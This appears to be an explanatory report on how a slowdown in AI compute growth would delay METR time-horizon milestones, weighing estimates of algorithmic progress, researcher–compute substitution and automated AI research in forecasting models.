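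Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 1.37 times as long. They take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. If research compute grew 4x a year, algorithms would improve 3.7x a year and effective compute would grow about 15x. The horizon would then double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured. This match is encouraging, but the inputs are very uncertain. The same framework implies algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x.

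About half the predicted slowdown comes from the assumption that algorithms need more compute to keep improving. Suppose research compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year but algorithms still improve 3.7x a year. The horizon's doubling time then lengthens from 6.8 months to 9.2 months, rather than to 13.6.

Two of the simplifications matter less. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation and let staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If training compute temporarily grows faster than experimental compute, the gain in one largely offsets the loss in the other, provided the developer started with a sensible split.

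### Testing the curve on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant and the algorithms stay the same, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. For Llama, they measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

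They fitted lines with a shared slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so larger models had less text relative to their size. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for Llama's changing ratio by calculating the least compute that could have trained each model equally well. This raised R-squared to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

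This is reasonable evidence that capability rises smoothly with training compute, but it comes from only two model families. It also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows.

Whitfill and colleagues accounted for the remaining flattening by fitting a curve that allows ε to fall as compute rises. R-squared increased to 0.972, and the projected delay for week-long tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. If returns do diminish this way, the simple rule underestimates the delay.

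### Turning OpenAI's budget into dates

To project future horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the series to 2030 with OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that the growth rate of 2029–30 would continue afterward. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

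The projected 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the projected delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

Higher bars are delayed more because a slowdown affects only the doublings that are still to come when it starts:

delay = doublings still needed × extra time per doubling

Suppose the 50% horizon reaches one month just as its doubling time lengthens from seven months to 14. The slowdown doesn't delay that milestone, but it does delay the same milestone at 80% success. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, finds that requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays a milestone by about a year on the seven-month trend. That year equals about 1.7 doublings, and each now takes seven months longer, so the 80% horizon reaches one month about a year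 later than it would have on the original trend. A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 3.6 doublings beyond a work-month, so a one-work-year horizon would come about two years late at 50% success and three years late at 80%.

### Going from 16 hours to a work-month

A work-month is about 167 hours. If the 50% horizon starts at 16 hours, it has to double log2(167 / 16) = 3.4 times to reach a work-month. That would take about 24 months at the old trend of one doubling every seven months, or about 14 months at a newer estimate of one every four months.

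Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, while research compute was growing 4x a year. Under the proportional rule, if compute growth slows to g times a year, the new doubling time is the old one multiplied by ln(4)/ln(g). The table shows when the horizon would reach a work-month if the slowdown started immediately. The middle column uses 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of new compute worldwide, and the last column uses 2x a year, which halves the logarithmic growth rate.

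| Doubling time before the slowdown | Compute still grows 4x | Compute growth falls to 2.5x | Compute growth falls to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 36 months (spring 2029) | 47 months (spring 2030) |
| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 20 months (end of 2027) | 27 months (summer 2028) |

The choice of doubling time affects the forecast about as much as halving compute growth does. A faster trend also shortens the delay from two years to just over one, because each lost doubling sets progress back by less time.

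An immediate slowdown is a pessimistic assumption. In the earlier example, a developer's reserves of market share, research chips and longer training runs lasted until the middle of 2029. If compute growth holds up until then, the 50% horizon on either trend reaches one work-month before the slowdown begins. The slowdown would mainly affect longer tasks and higher success rates, for which dates are less reliable anyway. The METR researcher advises against extending the trend much past one work-month, because AI systems that capable could speed up AI research.

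### Horizons sped up, but compute growth didn't

The proportional rule relies on steady growth from 2019 to 2025, but growth now appears to have sped up late in that period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or 10x a year. Dror Poleg's charting project *Old/New*, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also rose faster after 2024, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the speedup.

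Under the proportional rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would have required research compute to grow about 11x a year instead of 4x. Every growth rate in the data is far below 11x. New compute worldwide has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. OpenAI's research and development spending also grew 2.5x, from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. If the share spent on compute stayed the same, that increase bought about 3.3x as much compute after allowing for falling prices.

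One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers began using it heavily on reasoning and programming tasks around when horizon growth sped up. They started with very little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. That can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. Horizon growth would then fall back toward its old pace even if total compute kept growing 4x a year. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have permanently raised ε, so that a given increase in compute now lengthens the horizon more. In that case the proportional rule still works, but starting from a doubling time of four months.

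Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, such as METR's. METR finds that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Some of the recent speedup may therefore not carry over to ordinary jobs.

AI systems also use more inference compute per task than they used to, because they reason longer and take more steps. Whitfill and colleagues count only training and experimental compute, so when extra inference lengthens horizons, it looks like progress without any new compute. The rule would then need a term for inference compute. A developer short of inference chips could have a system with a long horizon but be unable to offer it widely at that level of performance.

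Developers' compute has also grown faster than the world's supply because developers have taken a larger share of it. This explains why a slowdown in worldwide chip sales after 2023 didn't slow the growth of the horizon, so forecasters should apply the rule to the developer's compute instead of the world's. But OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year, which is close to the old rate, so it can't explain why horizons started growing faster.

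The speedup could instead be a delayed effect of the sixfold growth in new compute worldwide in 2023. Developers need time to prepare larger training runs and to make full use of new chips for experiments. One commenter on a 2025 forecast by the blogger Vladimir Nesov guesses that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its rate. If that is right, Whitfill and colleagues' adjustment period of months is far too short. The rule would still hold in the long run, but horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as the effect of the 2023 surge wore off, even without a new hardware shortage. A slowdown in compute growth in 2029 would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

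When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the speedup happened at horizons well below that, so measurement problems are a poor explanation for it, but they make it hard to know whether the speedup has continued. METR also hasn't measured every leading model, so a flat stretch in its chart may only mean that results are missing.

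Reinforcement learning and extra inference best fit the timing of the recent speedup, but the evidence can't separate their effects or show how long they will last. Three doubling times are therefore plausible if compute growth halves, and a forecast that uses only one is too confident. If the whole four-month trend depends on compute, the doubling time becomes eight months, and the horizon grows from 16 hours in April 2026 to a work-month in mid-2028. If the recent boost also fades, the doubling time becomes 14 months and that date moves to early 2030. If compute explains only the old seven-month trend and the other causes continue unchanged, the doubling time becomes 5.6 months and the date is late 2027.

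### When spending stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the forecast the commenter was writing about, reaches a similar conclusion to Whitfill and colleagues without using time horizons. Nesov starts from the chips used to train leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s. By 2024 the largest training systems had about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in computing speed over four years, or 3.55x a year. His forecast for Abilene implied about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1.02 million for the end of November.

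Most of this growth came from spending. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion, while Nesov put Abilene's compute at $22–28 billion, which means spending grew about 2.35x a year. The rest came from compute per dollar, which improved about 1.4x a year. If spending kept growing at the same rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure very unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then.

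If spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, or 1.4x a year. Nesov estimates that training systems will have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes:

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

That is around 2050. Under the proportional rule, if compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, each doubling of the horizon takes almost four times as long. A doubling time of seven months becomes 26 months, and one of four months becomes 15.

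The result depends on what happens to prices and chip production after spending levels off. Another commenter expects chip output to grow 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x, for combined growth of 1.56x a year. Chipmakers could also cut their profit margins. Nesov calculates that removing all the avoidable margin would lower the cost of a training system by at most about 60% and shorten the 22 years by less than three. The savings might come before 2029, which would make the later slowdown sharper.

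Nesov's date for the slowdown may be slightly early. In a later post in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he expects that companies will not install most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems until 2029, although they were announced for 2027. A forecaster who assumes chips are widely used in the year they are announced for will date both the growth and the slowdown too early.

Nesov also expects a shortage of text. Many leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. This saves compute, but training such a model optimally takes more data. He estimates that a very sparse model trained on the $140 billion system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, used 36 and 40 trillion. Developers could repeat 100 trillion tokens of text 14 times to reach that total, but an earlier study found that repeating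 text works almost as well as using new text only up to about five times. If data runs short, ε would fall, and capability growth would slow by more than the proportional rule predicts. Developers could avoid some of this slowdown by putting more compute into reinforcement learning or training on video.

When Nesov wrote, there was little public evidence that reinforcement learning could keep improving models as developers gave it more compute. One study found that it raised success rates when models had only a few attempts at each problem, but that the original models did better with enough attempts (between eight and 400, depending on the benchmark). This suggested that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had. Horizons have grown rapidly since then, which makes it look less likely that reinforcement learning is strictly limited to existing abilities, though larger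 base models and extra inference may account for part of the growth.

### OpenAI's larger plans

Both projected slowdowns depend on future spending, and OpenAI has raised its plans since Whitfill and colleagues wrote. In early 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Nearly $440 billion of this was for training, including $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027.

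Instapundit's blog post *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a press report that gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and a decline in 2030. A blog is a weak source, but these figures fit the $440 billion total. Subtracting the first three years leaves $222 billion for 2029 and 2030, which averages $111 billion a year. Even under this larger plan, then, training spending roughly doubles each year until 2028 and then levels off.

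OpenAI's planned cloud spending has since risen to $750 billion, from the target of about $600 billion it gave investors in February, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. A July presentation then put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The February target covered only compute, so some of the 43% increase from February to July may come from a broader definition, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

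Higher total spending shortens the projected delay, but how much depends on when OpenAI spends the money. If it spends 43% more every year, its compute is 43% higher on any given date but grows no faster. While compute is growing 4x a year, OpenAI reaches each level of compute only three months earlier. Once growth has fallen to 1.4x a year, it reaches each level about a year earlier.

Spending the extra money late would help more. If the whole $191 billion difference between the $665 billion and $856 billion plans went to training in 2029 and 2030, training spending could grow about 1.4x a year after 2028 instead of shrinking slightly. With compute also getting 1.4x cheaper each year, research compute would grow about 2x a year, compared with 1.3x under the earlier plan. If the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 4x a year, it would double every 14 months with the extra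 spending and about every three years without it. This is close to the best case, because OpenAI will probably use much of the extra money to serve users.

The flat years at the end of the plan are also the least certain. A company seeking investment has to show when it will stop losing money, and OpenAI's early-2026 forecast showed positive cash flow in 2030. Its forecast of how much cash it would burn in 2028 rose from $11 billion in early 2025 to $85 billion a year later. If OpenAI keeps raising its planned spending as each year approaches, compute growth will slow later than the plan suggests.

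OpenAI still has to fund its plan. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. The plan also requires yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. A forecaster can apply the compute-to-capability rule to at least two spending paths, one that levels off after 2028 and one that keeps growing, and give the second more weight only if revenue keeps pace with the plan.

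## Judging whether better algorithms can make up for missing hardware

Under the proportional rule, algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. If they instead kept improving at their old rate, or sped up, they could make up for some of the missing hardware. Suppose a developer's compute grows 4x a year and its algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. If compute growth falls to 2x, algorithms have to improve 12 / 2 = 6x a year to keep effective compute growing at 12x. If compute stops growing, they have to improve 12x a year.

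Some published estimates of algorithmic progress are well above 6x a year, but a higher estimate also means that algorithms must improve faster to make up for a hardware slowdown. If algorithms already improve 10x a year, effective compute has been growing 40x a year, and algorithms would have to improve 20x a year to make up for the same slowdown. The estimates also measure different things, and nearly all come from years when compute was growing fast.

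### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and find the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date. The rate of progress is how fast that minimum falls. The other way is to fit an equation to data from many models, with the rate of progress as one of the estimated terms.

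*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, uses an equation. It starts from a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N (the adjustable values it learns) and the amount of training text D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training data are, and A, B, α and β are constants. The study assumes that each parameter and each piece of text contributes more to performance every year, at a steady rate, and estimates that rate from past models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8x reduction each year, which forecasters usually round to 3x.

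*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4x and an estimate of 3x based on the prices of open models. The 3x estimate reflects the cost of running models, so it is a weak check on an estimate about training them.

Ho has since become less confident in the 3x figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he points out that his equation gave every developer the same software quality at any one time. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

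Estimates based on a fixed capability level also often rest on a handful of models, and Ho found one that implied progress of 30,000x a year. The results depend on the level chosen, too. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known early model. Algorithms would have looked less important with an easier target, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, while almost all the improvement would have seemed to come from algorithms if the target had been much harder.

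Published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, range from 1.1x to 300x a year, including error bars. They mostly leave out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Ho's best guess for all training is 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates are also higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with them.

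Comparing two OpenAI models gives a lower figure. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores to calculate progress of 2x to 5x a year.

### Reaching an old capability and reaching a new one

The highest estimates describe how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published one such estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the post fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16x a year, while an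 average across scores, weighted by the analyst's judgment, fell about 60x. The post forecasts a 20x fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2x to 200x.

These rates lead to very different results after only two years. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and two years later another developer wants to match it using 1,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed.

| Yearly progress | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
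|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 months |
| 10x | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 11 days |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 19 hours |

Catching up is easier partly because the second developer can learn from the first one's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer trying to build a model more capable than any in existence has no better model to imitate.

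The MIRI rates probably also overstate how fast algorithms are improving. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, and many need less training compute partly because they use more inference compute.

A forecast of when smaller companies will match today's best models can therefore assume that algorithms improve 10x to 20x a year. A rate between 3x and 10x a year is safer for forecasting when a new capability will appear.

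### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Ho's 2024 study had attributed a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to individual inventions.

They first trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together overstated the total gain over the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. The predicted gain was 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

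They then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with size. Most components' gains didn't, but the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

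| Source of the gain | Compute saved at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to early Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7x |
| All the other changes included | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The total gain is 2.1x a year. The first two gains grow with the size of the training run, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Someone who had kept training with 10^16 FLOP might have gained only 20x over a decade, or about 1.35x a year.

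The same models can show fast algorithmic progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage grows about 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at 2x over ordinary Transformers. The growth over LSTMs comes from larger training runs, so it doesn't require any new inventions.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme formula to show what this could mean if compute stopped growing:

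capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20, with A still at 1,000, raises capability to 400.

The evidence for this view has large gaps. As Epoch AI notes, the experiments were so small that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and left out post-training. The total gain they found is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. Better data could account for much of the difference. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and artificially generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in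 training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Developers may also have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute would give researchers a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. We can't tell from the past record how well such a search would work, because the leading developers have never had to try it.

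### Inventions that needed few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures how much compute went into developing new methods. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for all the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. They were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them, though some still needed many chips for a short test. Barnett found that either capping each innovation at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

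However, the compute needed to develop better algorithms is rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 3.4x. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still a small share of a leading developer's hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even with no new chips it could in principle run more than 1,700 such projects at once.

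Barnett's numbers leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed developers keep secret. He also counts each innovation once, however useful it was, although in Gundlach and colleagues' results two changes mattered far more than all the others combined.

The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. The experiments in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, about a millionth of the compute Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But most of the Transformer's benefit came from the huge training runs that followed. If compute stops growing, researchers can keep inventing algorithms, but developers can no longer get larger gains from existing ones by training larger models. Researchers may also miss some new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale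 can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

A developer with a fixed number of chips could still speed up its research by using AI systems as additional researchers. How much this helps depends on how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, adding enough researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

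Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two. If researchers L and research compute K start at 1 and matter equally, research effort is:

F = (½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table keeps compute at 1 and multiplies the number of researchers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

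| Elasticity σ | 10x researchers | 100x researchers | 1,000x researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x effort | 35x | 330x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Automated researchers can replace a great deal of hardware if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and hardware is 2.58, but if it is 0.5, research effort never exceeds twice its starting level, however many researchers the developer adds.

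Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time. If developers responded by buying much more compute per researcher, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This calculation gave the 2.58 in the table.

They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, which keep growing. In this version, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a developer can run, and each of those has become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers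 are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and research compute is mostly a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. Assuming a fixed ratio especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run never changed.

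Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note that rejects the compute objection, thinks automated researchers could get around the shortage. Whitfill and Wu describe possible ways to do this, such as designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones, or testing ideas on smaller models. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of the frontier model, the same compute can run a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time improvement like this raises the limit that compute places on progress. To remove that limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which is hardest for methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

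If σ is below 1, a software-only acceleration becomes very unlikely. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it would happen only if each improvement in algorithms made the next one so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the acceleration requires only that research by AI systems outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

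### How the AI Futures Model combines hardware and automated research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that includes both slower compute growth and automated research. Its developers also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The model divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends when AI can do all of a leading developer's coding. To estimate when this will happen, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the estimated length required for full coding automation. It projects slower growth if compute or other inputs grow more slowly, and faster growth as AI speeds up research. By default, horizons can also grow faster than exponentially, because a system that beats humans at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

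In the second stage, AI systems develop research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn more from the results. Automated coding gets experiments running sooner, but this helps a developer less if it has too little compute for experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI systems' research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

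A compute slowdown therefore delays full coding automation and then leaves the automated coders with fewer experiments to run. In some simulations, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, progress stalls until the developer gets more compute. Improvements in research taste partly make up for the slowdown because each experiment yields more. In most simulations, software also contributes more than half of the progress toward human-level AI, so a given cut in hardware growth delays that milestone less than it would if hardware contributed most of the progress.

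Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gets a median date of late 2030 for full coding automation with his own settings. He moves that date to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of data. He gives a 10% chance that full coding automation arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it takes until 2085 or later. He puts the chance that superintelligence follows within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

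The previous model gave 2027 or 2028 for a similar milestone, and the new one gives dates about three to five years later. Most of that difference came from a change in how the model treats AI's effect on research before full automation, and less came from new data. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's projection, the compute slowdown delayed AI's ability to do month-long tasks by four years. Assumptions about automated research can therefore shift a forecast date as much as assumptions about data center construction.

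### Evidence from 2026 on AI speeding up AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two requirements for a software-only acceleration. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it has to do them with less and less compute. If the share stops growing, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If efficiency stops improving, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

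The first limit can be calculated. Suppose AI does a share α of all research tasks and its labor is free and unlimited. Total research effort can then rise at most by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how well research tasks substitute for each other, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. At that value, research effort rises at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them.

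Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a rough estimate of the current share. It divides the company's model-development work into 378 categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI could do that 26% entirely by itself, the formula would limit the increase in research effort to 2.2-fold. The real limit is probably lower, because people still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't check those ratings because the company publishes only totals.

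Tadepalli estimates how much each requirement improves when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both results are above 1. He gets 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07, barely enough, for efficiency. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both results are above 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns against reading this figure as a probability.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration never happens in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers. Adding shortages of experimental and training compute would make acceleration less likely.

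Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The threshold comes from two estimates:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5%, when capability is measured as the exponential of the index.

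Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the feedback is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

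This result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10x a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% is enough. But technical workers who answered a METR survey put their productivity gain at only 1.4x to 2x. Even a 2x gain over the same 16 points is only 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either assumption.

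Other measurements show AI contributing more to research. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its models with those by its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures the company's use of AI, and its research progress may have sped up much less.

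A METR experiment found that the benefits of more AI labor can shrink quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer systems or better instructions could change them.

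When AI helps with only one part of the work, progress can also speed up briefly and then stop. Suppose two steps each use half the compute in a training run, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost no compute. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until AI can make the other step more efficient as well.

AI is clearly helping with AI research, but nothing so far shows that progress could keep accelerating without more hardware. A forecaster should treat that possibility as a separate scenario with a substantial probability. Adding a little extra algorithmic progress to the main forecast would hide it.

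### Choosing an assumption and reporting its effect

The main forecast needs a number for how much of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Call this share s. When compute growth changes, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithms becomes:

new rate = old rate × (1 − s + s × new compute growth / old compute growth)

All the growth rates in the formula are logarithmic. The value of s is 1 under the proportional rule and 0 if algorithms keep improving at the same rate however fast compute grows. Suppose a capability is 24 months away on the old trend, with compute growing 4x a year. The table shows how long it would take if compute growth fell to 2x a year or stopped, for two estimates of past algorithmic progress.

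| Share that depends on compute | Compute 2x, algorithms 3x | Compute 2x, algorithms 10x | Compute stops, algorithms 3x | Compute stops, algorithms 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 months | 30 months | 54 months | 38 months |
| Half | 39 months | 37 months | 109 months | 77 months |
| All | 48 months | 48 months | never | never |

The higher estimate of algorithmic progress changes the forecast dates less than one might expect, because the old trend already includes past algorithmic progress. Raising the estimate only means that hardware contributed less to that trend.

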